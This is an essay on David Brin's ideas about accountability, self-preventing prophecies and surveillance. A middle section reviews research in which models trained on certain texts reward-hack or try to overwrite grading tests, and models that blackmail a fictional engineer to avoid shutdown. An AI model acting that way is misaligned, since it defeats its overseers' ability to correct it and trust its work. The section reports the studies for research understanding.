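# David Brin on Singularity 1 on 1: transparency, AI and self-preventing prophecies

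## The 2012 interview and the idea behind Brin's answers

David Brin is an American science-fiction writer with a doctorate in physics. His best-known novels are the Uplift series, in which humans breed dolphins and chimpanzees to human-level intelligence, and his best-known nonfiction book is *The Transparent Society* (1998), about surveillance and privacy. In debates about technology, he argues that a frightening story can help prevent the future it describes, that surveillance does the least harm when ordinary citizens can use it too, and that AI systems should compete to catch one another's errors and misdeeds, as he proposes in *AIlien Minds*. In November 2012 he was a guest on Nikola Danaylov's podcast about the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow.

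Danaylov studied political science, philosophy and economics before launching the programme as Singularity 1 on 1 in 2009, according to Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov Media Page*. He later renamed it Singularity.FM. It consists mostly of long interviews with scientists, philosophers, novelists and entrepreneurs, including Ray Kurzweil and Noam Chomsky. It is still running, and Podfriend's directory entry *Singularity.FM* lists 332 episodes, with new ones as recent as May 2026.

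### What the two men discussed

The Brin episode, "What's Important Isn't Me. And It Isn't You. It's Us!", came out on 29 November 2012. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* lists it at 57 minutes. Danaylov had meant to record it that summer, but he got a concussion the day before the planned recording. He posted audio and video without a transcript. The written record is the accompanying page of notes, Danaylov's *David Brin* (2012), which consists of a list of subjects, one favourite quotation (the line in the title) and a correction.

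The list begins with Brin's interest in science fiction, writing and civilization. Next is *The Postman*, his novel about a drifter in a ruined America who puts on a dead postman's uniform. Kevin Costner turned the novel into a film in 1997. Then come postmodernism, progress, ethics and objective reality, followed by pessimistic and optimistic science fiction. The list also includes George Orwell's *1984* as a "self-preventing" prophecy, Brin's name for a warning that helps stop what it describes. After that come the book *Star Wars on Trial*, with Yoda as "one of the most evil characters", and Brin's new novel, *Existence*. *DAVID BRIN's podcast interviews and discussions*, on Brin's site, has a shorter list that adds the singularity.

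Neither list includes surveillance or artificial intelligence. *The Transparent Society* appears in Danaylov's notes only in the short biography at the bottom. The hour-long interview may well have touched on AI, since it is hard to discuss the singularity without it, but neither man wrote down anything Brin said about it that day. The sources for his views on AI are from other years and other places.

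Brin had already published his opinion on most of the topics on the list, including postmodernism. In *Disputation Arenas*, a 2000 article in the Ohio State Journal on Dispute Resolution, he opposed the fashion for treating truth as a matter of viewpoint. He held that some claims are true and others false, that some policies are better than others, and that these notions need no defence beyond their usefulness. A philosopher would want a stronger defence, since useful beliefs can be false, but Brin's argument requires only the modest part of the claim, that people can sometimes find out they were wrong.

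Oedipus came up in the interview, where Danaylov attributed the tragedy to Aristophanes, an error he later corrected to Sophocles. Brin had used the play before as his favourite example of bad storytelling. In *"Star Wars" despots vs. "Star Trek" populists* (1999), an essay for Salon, he compared watching it to watching a hooked fish thrash on a line. Oedipus can do nothing, because fate has decided the outcome. For Brin, science fiction starts from the opposite idea, that children may learn from their parents' mistakes, or may fail to when they could have. He therefore doesn't object to gloomy stories as such, and the same essay praises *1984*, *On the Beach* and *Fahrenheit 451*.

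Brin objects to helplessness as a habit. In a 2016 Nautilus interview, *Yoda Is Dead but Star Wars' Dubious Lessons Live On*, he blamed laziness when asked why films so rarely show institutions working. A writer has to keep the heroes in danger for ninety minutes, which is hard if they can call the police and competent people arrive. It is easier to invent a world without competent officials, and Brin thinks that after enough such films, audiences start to believe they live in one.

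*Existence* takes place around 2050. An astronaut who clears debris from orbit catches a crystal about a metre long, apparently a message in a bottle from alien civilizations. The world has to work out whether it is a hoax and, if not, what the virtual aliens inside it want. The plot draws on the Fermi paradox, which is that the universe ought to contain many civilizations older than ours, yet nobody has found a trace of one. Brin catalogued about seventy explanations in a 1983 paper. In *David Brin*, a 2012 Lightspeed interview about the novel, he complained that famous scientists tend to pick one explanation and declare the question settled. He preferred to keep considering all of them and look for the flaws in each.

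### The case against Yoda

In the Salon essay, Brin objects to who gets to decide things in *Star Wars*, not to the films as entertainment; he adored *The Empire Strikes Back*. He argued that in George Lucas's galaxy the right to rule is hereditary, good rulers follow their feelings without evidence or argument, and ordinary people can choose only which branch of a gifted family to die for. A sufficiently important person in it can also get away with anything. Darth Vader helps kill billions, but he saves his own son and appears among the smiling spirits of the good at the end of *Return of the Jedi*. Brin imagined Hitler's lawyer trying that defence at Nuremberg. *The Dark Side*, a later version of the essay, opens with Lucas's remark to the New York Times that there is "probably no better form of government than a good despot".

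Brin's harshest criticism is of Yoda, the small green sage who trains the Jedi knights. Yoda teaches that anger leads to evil, even anger at murder, and Brin asked for one example of someone whose anger at Hitler made them join the Nazi party. Yoda and his colleague Obi-Wan also lie to the young hero Luke. Brin told Nautilus that in the prequels, Yoda overrules another Jedi who has found evidence of a plot against the Republic and wants to report it. He told Lightspeed that even Yoda's maxim "Do or do not, there is no try" is bad advice, because people learn by trying things, then repeating what worked and dropping what didn't. Some of this is comic nitpicking, but the serious charge is that Yoda keeps secrets from the public he serves and answers to nobody, so his mistakes go uncorrected until they have killed most of the people who relied on him.

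Brin's counterexample is *Star Trek*. Its heroes also defy their superiors, but they do so to correct a mistake or expose a particular villain, and the institution survives and may even improve. The rebels of *Star Wars*, Brin wrote in Salon, have "no recourse in law or markets or science or democracy", a list that is key to understanding the rest of his thinking.

The quarrel grew into *Star Wars on Trial*, a book in the form of a mock court case, with Brin prosecuting, the novelist Matthew Woodring Stover defending, and other writers as witnesses. A reader at Crooked Timber's *Good Stuff Sunday* (2012) described Brin as a progressive Plato prosecuting the poets. The first charge was that the films' politics are anti-democratic and elitist. A fan replies in Reviews from My Couch's *'Star Wars on Trial' Part I* that a film can portray elites without recommending them. This defense works fairly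 well for the prequels, which tell the fall of the Republic as a tragedy, but less well for Vader's pardon, which the audience is plainly meant to enjoy.

It is unclear how much of this Brin means. He told Lightspeed that it was all a fun riff on a hit, and Nautilus that almost no viewer notices Lucas's politics and that children go home having learned to be brave and stick by their friends. But in 1999 he had written that a message repeated often enough will sway people, especially children. These views conflict. If his later view is right, the films do little political damage, and the essay is more useful for understanding what he fears than as evidence that Hollywood is bringing it about.

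### Why people need critics they did not choose

Brin's fear of unaccountable elites rests on an argument about error, which begins with self-deception. Everybody mistakes some private impressions for facts. Brin told Lightspeed that one cause is righteous indignation, which is pleasurable in much the way a drug is, and that any honest person can remember the glow of being right while the enemy was so very wrong. Looking harder doesn't help someone in that state, because they would have to spot the mistake using the same judgement that led them to make it.

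Other people are better placed to spot a person's delusions. Their own are usually different, and they are keen to point out a rival's. Brin (2022) summarizes this idea in an aphorism: "Criticism Is The Only Known Antidote to Error".

Nobody enjoys the antidote, and the powerful can refuse to take it. In his 1998 essay *Akademos*, Brin wrote that past rulers crushed free speech, which helped them keep their thrones but led them into "horrific blunders in statecraft". He adds there that each of us would be a tyrant given the chance, and that few are mature enough to hold themselves accountable. Preaching is therefore no use. By his reckoning, elites passed laws against lying for six thousand years and were themselves the worst liars.

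The remaining option is to ensure that nobody, however powerful, can escape critics who have a motive to look for mistakes. *Science as the ultimate accountability process* (Brin, 2025) calls this reciprocal accountability, in which people watch one another "laterally" and speak up when they see a mistake. In another blog post from the same month, Brin numbered the steps and credited the escape from feudal misrule to social equality combined with free speech, which together took away the power of kings and lords to avoid criticism.

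Brin's argument depends most on the claim that people's delusions differ. He grants that whole societies can share one, "sometimes with dire results", and in that case rivalry doesn't help, because the critics miss the same errors. His historical evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He wrote in *Disputation Arenas* that for every crisis that takes society by surprise, a thousand others seem never to have arrived because somebody gave warning in time. That may be true, but nobody has a list of the disasters that did not happen. Societies that tolerated critics also differed from feudal ones in many other ways, including trade and technology, and any of these might account for part of their success, so the record is compatible with Brin's explanation but also with others.

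In the same article, Brin also discusses two books that argue criticism can be plentiful but worthless. The linguist Deborah Tannen attacks the reflex of fighting over questions that do not call for a fight, and the sociologist Barry Glassner thinks constant alarm has misled Americans about how dangerous their lives are. Brin partly agrees with both. He thinks quarrelling brings people closer to the truth only when it happens inside an institution that puts it to use.

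### Courts, laboratories and cheats

He calls such institutions accountability arenas. In 2000 he named science, democracy, the courts and fair markets, none of which the rebels in *Star Wars* could turn to for help. The people in these arenas want money, office, victory or fame, and Brin does not expect that to change. But generations of adjustments to the rules have made the better theory or product more likely to win.

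A trial is the clearest example. The two sides first prepare separately. Because conversations between lawyer and client are confidential, a litigant can admit the weak points of a case and work on them without revealing them to the opponent. Brin calls this the centrifugal phase, since it drives the parties apart. In the centripetal phase that follows, the rules bring them into one room, where each has to answer the other's evidence before a neutral judge or jury. The process works even if neither lawyer loves the truth, as long as each benefits from exposing the other's falsehoods and someone else makes the decision. Each case produces a winner and a loser, and over many cases, Brin adds, the law evolves.

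Scientists do much the same, with laboratories for the first phase, conferences and journals for the second, and nature in place of the jury. They also learn in training to say "I might be wrong", though Brin trusts their competitiveness more than their modesty. He returned to the subject in 2025 in a reply to the writer Chris Said, who argues that science has a serious fraud problem and wants to pay whistle-blowers. Brin liked the idea of payments but thought the alarm exaggerated, because scientists themselves had uncovered the frauds Said cites. His point is fair, but it shows only that scientists catch some fakes, not how many they miss. Brin adds, without giving figures, that falsehood is orders of magnitude rarer in science than in any other human endeavour.

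Brin also uses the two phases to diagnose the internet. In 2000 he already thought it was superb at the first, letting like-minded people gather behind passwords, but had almost nothing to make them come out and face their opponents. So he proposed a fifth arena, in which advocates on an issue such as gun control would argue online for months before a jury and a panel of stubborn questioners. They would post their positions as separate testable claims. Each side would then have to restate the other's view, and a team whose version the jury found inaccurate would be eliminated. Only then would the main debate begin, with wagers on any prediction that later evidence could settle. An online forum run by Caltech and the RAND Corporation in 1996 was a small precedent. The proposal's weakness is that an advocacy group with a shaky case can refuse to take part, whereas a court can summon a defendant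 and a scientist has to publish to have a career. Brin saw this problem and hoped that prize money and the shame of refusing a challenge would be enough to overcome it.

Even when rivals are eager to expose each other, competition needs rules because cheats can win. A researcher who invents data publishes sooner than one who collects them, and a seller who hides a defect can undercut one who repairs it. Where such tricks succeed, honest competitors have to copy them or leave, and the competition ends up rewarding concealment. Big winners can also shut out new competitors. Brin explains feudalism this way, telling Lightspeed that the lords made sure a peasant's child never got to compete fairly with their own sons. He thinks the political left has forgotten how creative competition is, and the right has forgotten that it needs a level playing field. His usual example is sport, which he had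 added to the arenas by the time of *AI SciFi*, a 2023 Skeptic podcast. A league would quickly collapse without strict regulation, and nobody considers the referee an enemy of competition. In a talk summarized by the Potomac Institute, he said that only regulated competition has ever brought people the benefits of competing.

Referees have interests too, and whoever writes the rules is well placed to bend them. When Lightspeed asked how to keep competition fair without overregulating it, Brin joked that nobody should expect definite answers from him, then gave one prescription, which was to let information flow openly so that billions of people can see what the powerful are doing. He had also written in *Akademos* that every arena works best when all the players have fair access to information. But in his account of a trial, the two parties first prepare in secret, and he thinks they need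 that secrecy. Openness therefore can't mean that everyone sees everything, and Brin has to explain what people may keep secret and from whom.

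## Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-preventing prophecy is a warning that works because people believe it and act. Brin's main statement of the idea is *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, an essay he wrote for a 1999 conference at the University of Chicago Law School. Its chief example is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Brin thinks the novel frightened millions of readers so badly that they resolved to fight anything resembling Big Brother, and that this may be part of why Big Brother never arrived. His other examples include Rachel Carson's pesticide book *Silent Spring*, the nuclear films *On the Beach*, *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, and *Das Kapital*.

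Brin told Caltech's alumni site that the best science-fiction authors "aim to prevent", and that they don't need accuracy, only enough plausibility to shake people up. This idea is hard to test, because the disaster fails to happen both when a warning works and when there was never any danger.

The sociologist Robert Merton had described the general pattern decades earlier. In a 1948 essay he defined a "self-fulfilling prophecy" as a false belief that makes people act in ways that bring it about. For example, if depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and all withdraw their money, the bank fails. Merton had also described predictions that defeat themselves in 1936, using Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer as his example. The prediction encouraged workers to organize, which slowed their impoverishment. Brin presumably has something similar in mind when he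 lists *Das Kapital*. But Marx wanted the revolution he predicted, so the book fits Merton's category of self-defeating predictions better than Brin's, which is for warnings about harm.

### Useful warnings and idiot plots

Most gloomy stories don't qualify as self-preventing prophecies. Brin's 2013 essay *Our Favorite Cliché* criticizes films that lack competent officials. He calls this kind of story an "idiot plot", a term that also covers teenagers in a haunted house deciding to split up. His theory is that writers do this to keep the hero in peril, and he proposes a way to test it. If he is right, writers should allow society some competence when the villain is strong enough to endanger the hero anyway. His example is *Independence Day*, where the alien invaders are so powerful that the American government and military can be good at their jobs. The prediction is neat, but Brin chose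 the film used to test it.

Brin's usual example of a wasted warning is the work of Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*. Crichton's characters blame scientific arrogance for their troubles, but Brin told Gizmodo that the real cause in every case is secrecy, which keeps outsiders from criticizing the project until the dinosaurs are loose. He suggests that the park could have opened with herbivores and added one T. rex ten years later, after testing the security systems. If the stories blamed secrecy instead of science, viewers would learn what to do differently rather than only to stop. Brin prefers films about a particular failure, such as *Gattaca* on genetic testing or *Enemy of the State* on unequal access to surveillance.

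He also told Gizmodo that formulaic dystopias do more harm than good, because they teach that our neighbours are sheep and that no democratic institution deserves trust. The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested something close to this in three experiments published in 2018, using dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. They found no evidence that it reduced political trust, but it did make people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. These results don't support Brin's fear about trust. They give some support to his belief that dystopias breed rebels, though he might not welcome the willingness to justify violence. The experiments measured short-term effects on opinions, so they don't show what a lifetime of such stories does.

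### What would have to be true

Brin's causal claim has four parts:

1. The danger was real.
2. The work reached many people.
3. It changed what they did.
4. That change averted the danger.

Brin concedes that whether any of these works made a difference "can never be proved", but he says nobody can deny that each made large numbers of people pay more attention to a particular way things could go wrong. That is a much smaller claim, since people can pay attention to a danger for years without doing anything about it. But he also concedes a little too much. Surveys, diaries and government orders can show whether a work changed what people thought or did, even though they can't show how the twentieth century would have gone without Orwell.

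*Nineteen Eighty-Four* does well on the first two parts. Stalin's Soviet Union had secret police and total propaganda when the book came out in 1949, although it is much less clear that Britain or America was heading the same way. No one disputes the book's reach. For its effect on behaviour, Brin points to Hollywood, where nearly every hero defies some authority in the first ten minutes, and he credits Orwell with helping to ensure that citizens can turn cameras on the authorities too. Yet *Our Favorite Cliché* describes European and American storytelling as having always favoured the lone individual. If so, the taste for rebels came before the book and may explain why people loved it. The Soviet Union banned the book, so it had the fewest readers where the danger was greatest. One commenter on Brin's blog worried that some people had used it as an instruction manual, though most had read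 it as a warning.

### Nuclear war on television

The evidence is better for *The Day After*, because researchers knew in advance that it would air. In November 1983, ABC broadcast this film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and 46% of American homes tuned in, according to Nielsen figures reported by KTVZ. David Craig, a television producer and professor who wrote a book about the film, argues in WGBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that fiction reached a larger audience than news programmes about the arms race could.

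The film had little effect on public opinion about a freeze on nuclear weapons, the policy question that most excited both sides, although many people had expected it to turn the public against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience at more than 80 million and ran random national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. Besides policy, they asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They disputed the impression that reports of opinion polls had given.

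One possible reason is that the film frightened viewers without showing them how to remove the threat. Steyaert (1985) hypothesized that this would make them less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, and tested the idea by giving 63 undergraduates questionnaires before and after the film. Another possible reason is that Americans were already frightened. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, notes that expectations of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast. Brin, for example, told WGBH that as a child, after years of duck-and-cover drills at school, he wanted his mother to buy a used railway tank car and bury it in the backyard as a shelter.

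A film can influence policy by persuading the president, even if it doesn't persuade the public. Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before it aired, over his chief of staff's objections. Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". But the same entry concludes with something he already believed, that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. In March he had proposed a missile defence meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. That autumn the Soviets also shot down a Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. The film probably had some influence, but nobody can say how much.

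The record is clearer for *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Brin takes the story from *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film and asked his top general whether such a thing could happen. About a week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. That answer led Reagan to sign the first presidential directive on computer security in September 1984. But the directive dealt with spies and intruders in government computers, and it is hard to say that it averted an accidental war like the one in the film, or that such a war was close.

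Brin told Caltech that retired generals now admit the older nuclear films helped prevent war, but he didn't name any generals. He could have cited Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist. Schelling credited *Red Alert*, the novel that Stanley Kubrick turned into *Dr. Strangelove*, with making governments see the value of direct communication between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, but the recent Cuban missile crisis, when messages took hours to arrive, might have been enough to persuade them without the novel.

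### The warnings nobody remembers

Brin's examples are flawed because he chose them knowing how things turned out. The famous narrow escapes in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, a companion essay, include the ozone hole and the absence of nuclear war. Even a full list of escapes would not show whether warnings prevent disasters, because it would leave out warnings that failed and dangers that passed without a famous warning.

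Brin acknowledges that many warnings fail. He told Gizmodo that humanity can stare at an oncoming disaster like a deer in the headlights, and gave the rise of Hitler, tobacco and climate change as examples. The ozone hole poses a different problem for his argument, because chemists found it and governments agreed a treaty without any novel or film playing the part he gives to Orwell. Brin says fixing it demanded less sacrifice from vested interests than climate change does. If the sacrifice required decides the outcome, the quality of the warning may matter little.

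He also credits science fiction with helping to bring about the moratorium on genetic engineering and the safety rules that biologists worked out at Asilomar. He places this in the 1980s, but the Asilomar conference met in 1975. Biologists themselves had called for the pause. If a thriller influenced them, a likely candidate is Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1969 bestseller about a deadly microbe.

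Sometimes the danger was smaller than in the story. *Soylent Green* (1973) showed a starving, overcrowded New York in 2022. Harvests grew faster than the film's premise allowed, much more because of plant breeding and fertilizer than because of the film's influence.

### When the warning teaches the danger

Warnings may also bring the danger closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, helping the laboratory DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, so the ranking deserves little weight, but warnings could plausibly have this effect. Someone who becomes convinced that a technology is very powerful and on its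 way may decide that a careful person should build it first, and that they are the right person to do it.

Brin told Gizmodo that people will watch AI closely because films have shown them what could go wrong, but that the AIs "will have watched all our dire warning films" too. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the AIs in that text mostly lie and grab power, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same, and then behave that way itself, which would make the warning a self-fulfilling prophecy.

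Researchers can test this version of the question by training the same model again on different text, an experiment nobody can do with Orwell. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between an aligned action, in keeping with what its developers intend, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown.

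The table gives the share of misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article-based questions, but not in the textbook-based ones.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
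| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Bad examples had surprisingly little effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 51% and didn't change it on the textbook questions. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so the rise could mean that the model was getting worse or merely that it was less sure what to do. But when the team added the hostile documents only at the very end of pretraining, the rate on the article questions rose to 74%. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered.

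The results in the last column, where the team told each model that it was helpful, honest and harmless, are stranger still. After identical post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen examples of it. The late additions did not bring this improvement and left the rate at 43%. All of these figures come from small models picking between two written options for what an AI would do, and their picks may differ from what a capable system does when it has tools and a task.

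An earlier Anthropic experiment did look at behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. In the largest model, these documents raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents describing an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training then removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code.

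In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated the test on a model about the size of its o4-mini, using the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. The two-option questions showed the expected pattern, with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, models that had read about good AIs and models that had read about bad ones did about equally well, and both matched or beat a model that had read neither. On tasks where the model had to act, the three averaged about the same. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any reading about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more salient, so the model learns good conduct faster later. If that is right, a warning can affect a machine roughly as Brin thinks *Nineteen Eighty-Four* affected its readers.

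A small number of later training examples can also override what a model learned from earlier documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for trading ships. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about a charter that put fair rules above profit. The model followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When they changed 164 of its 8,192 later training examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. A model trained to prefer profit also lost much of its preference after a similar amount of contrary training, so early lessons don't look secure, whether good or bad.

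### Is science fiction to blame?

Anthropic has come closest to blaming the genre. In tests in 2025, its models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind the headline. They think Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model had to act on its own it fell back on expectations from pretraining, which it had probably learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's written principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that stories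 can help, but it doesn't show that older stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

The type of story seems to matter too. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction did much worse than their short, direct documents about AIs in dangerous situations. They suspect that too much of a novel's text is plot and scenery.

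Models can also learn bad behavior from stories about humans. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories containing only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Models in these experiments picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant, so helpful people influenced them more than dismissive ones did. Removing fictional AIs like HAL 9000 from the training data would still leave many stories in which decent people turn spiteful when someone is rude to them.

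Some people have concluded that researchers should say less in public about how AI might go wrong. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, argues from the reward-hacking experiment that publishing such descriptions could make those failures more likely. By Brin's reasoning, this would be a mistake, because it would hide the danger from the people who might prevent it. The results in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly support him. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered misaligned choices to 31%, while keeping it and adding examples of AI behaving well lowered them to 9%. The team still sees a case for filtering out some details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning. But many of its most effective documents describe the danger openly, showing an AI that considers the harmful action and then decides against it.

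## Reciprocal transparency: surveillance that citizens can use too

Brin's preference for exposing dangers over hiding them also runs through *The Transparent Society* (1998), his book about surveillance. In the first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he imagines two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, the pictures go only to police headquarters, where officers scan them for lawbreaking and perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the second, anyone can view any camera's picture on a wristwatch television. A woman out late checks that nobody is lurking around the corner. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows procedure because she knows strangers are watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters, where citizens can watch bookings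 and even the camera control room.

Brin calls the second arrangement reciprocal transparency: the people being watched can also see the watchers and use the same information. In ordinary surveillance, the police or an employer watch people who can't watch them in return. Sousveillance is watching from below, as when a bystander films an arrest. Brin calls it "the wellspring of freedom" on *David Brin's transparency page*. A country with plenty of sousveillance can still differ from the second city if its police don't share their own footage.

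Brin does not want to abolish privacy either. Homes in the second city are off limits, and he admits that he would find it hard to get used to either city. He rejects only a supposed right to act against other people anonymously. Roughly, people may keep their home life secret but not what they do in public or to others. This rule is incomplete, because Brin also wants clients' conversations with their lawyers to stay confidential, and those happen in offices and often concern other people. He leaves many such decisions to the second city's residents, including whether convicted felons may use the cameras, which could help them follow someone home, and whether anyone may search the whole network for one face.

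### Why Brin would not ban the cameras

Brin starts from the claim that nobody can stop cameras and databases. Britain already had more than 300,000 public cameras when he wrote, and the price of a disguised camera had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. He expected palm-sized drones to follow, regardless of the law.

He also thinks that a ban would stop only ordinary people from watching. The rich, the police and the technically skilled would keep their devices and hide them better, so privacy laws would just "make the bugs smaller", a phrase he borrows from the novelist Robert Heinlein. Residents of his first city may even believe an official announcement that the cameras have gone. If the powerful will see everything anyway, the only choice left is whether everyone else can see too. Brin expects that when they can, officials will have to answer for what they do, for the same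 reason that rivals in a court or a laboratory have to answer each other. If he had to choose, he would put accountability before privacy, because people need a check on the powerful to stay free, and free people can then demand some privacy.

He doubts that anyone has to choose, and uses the example of a restaurant to explain why. Diners hold private conversations in a crowded room without masks or screens, partly because anyone who stares risks the embarrassment of being caught. If a law required paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch without that risk, so the diners would have less privacy.

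The analogy works for a man staring from the next table. But Peter McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points out that it fails for someone who films the whole room and watches the recording at home, because no diner feels singled out and the only people likely to notice are filming too. Surveillance cameras and databases are much more like the person filming than the man staring.

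### Is information worth more to the police?

The best-known objection came from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure keeps a balance only between people who already have similar power. Suppose a police officer stops you and asks for identification. The officer can then search police databases for your name, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can't do anything comparable with it.

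Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration. The value of information is its amount raised to an exponent equal to the holder's power, which is 1 for a citizen and 3 for the police. Each side starts with two units of information, and anyone who can see the cameras' pictures gets a third.

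| Situation | Value to citizens | Value to police | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras | 2¹ = 2 | 2³ = 8 | 6 |
| Many cameras, only police see the pictures | 2¹ = 2 | 3³ = 27 | 25 |
| Many cameras, everyone sees the pictures | 3¹ = 3 | 3³ = 27 | 24 |
| Everyone sees, and citizens organize (power 2) | 3² = 9 | 3³ = 27 | 18 |

Schneier is in effect comparing the first row with the third. Both sides get the same extra unit, but the gap grows from 6 to 24. Brin is comparing the second row with the third, where sharing narrows the gap slightly in this example. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on whether a world with few cameras is still possible, because sharing many cameras is worse than having few, but better than not sharing them.

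*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply to Schneier, argues that free societies exist to solve this problem. One method is to set elites against one another, such as regulators against tycoons and trial lawyers against corporations. Another is for citizens to pool their influence in associations, which raises what Brin calls their common "Schneier exponent" (see the table's last row). He added that secrecy would give the powerful an even greater advantage.

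Brin's reply is a good answer for groups over the long run, but it does little for the driver at the roadside. A civil-liberties association can sue a police department next year, but it can't stop an officer from adding a name to a watch list tonight and may never find out about the list. Associations also mostly need information about the police, not about their own members' movements, so the reply supports opening up the government more than opening up everyone.

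Schneier favoured cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he opposed mass surveillance of ordinary people. Brin objected that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that elites will write the definition and exploit every exception. Brin's objection is a serious one for a billionaire or the head of a pressure group, but much less so for a detective on duty, and public-records laws already treat government differently from private citizens.

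McCluskey argues in his review that even if citizens could see everything, abuses would continue when too few people objected to them. Most of the corruption he knows of is fairly open, such as campaign contributions that reward politicians for limiting sugar imports. Each shopper loses too little to change their vote over it, while the sugar producers gain enough to keep paying, so the arrangement continues even though it is public. He adds that slavery and apartheid had open support from large parts of the population.

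For this reason, McCluskey cares more about helping unpopular minorities keep secrets than about uncovering plots. Brin's counterexample in the book was gay people, who won far more acceptance by coming out than by hiding. McCluskey thinks tolerance was already growing and had made coming out safer. If he is right, openness can speed up tolerance but can't be relied on to create it.

### How much crime do cameras prevent?

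Brin thought the short-term benefits of cameras were "obvious and dramatic". His main example was the English town of King's Lynn, where he wrote that sixty cameras cut crime in and around the areas they covered to one seventieth of its former level. He also cited a 68% fall in crime across Glasgow.

*CCTV in Town Centres* (Brown 1995), published by the British government three years before Brin's book, gives a much less dramatic account of King's Lynn. It analysed crime around 19 cameras in the town's car parks. Car theft there fell to almost zero, but vehicle crime had been falling before the cameras arrived, and the numbers were very small to begin with. Burglary fell sharply while it rose elsewhere in the county, which is better evidence that the cameras worked. After 12 to 15 months, however, criminal damage began to rise again, and burglary also rose to a lesser extent. Crime had also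 fallen sharply when the town's first cameras were installed on an industrial estate in 1987, but the estate got a new perimeter fence as well.

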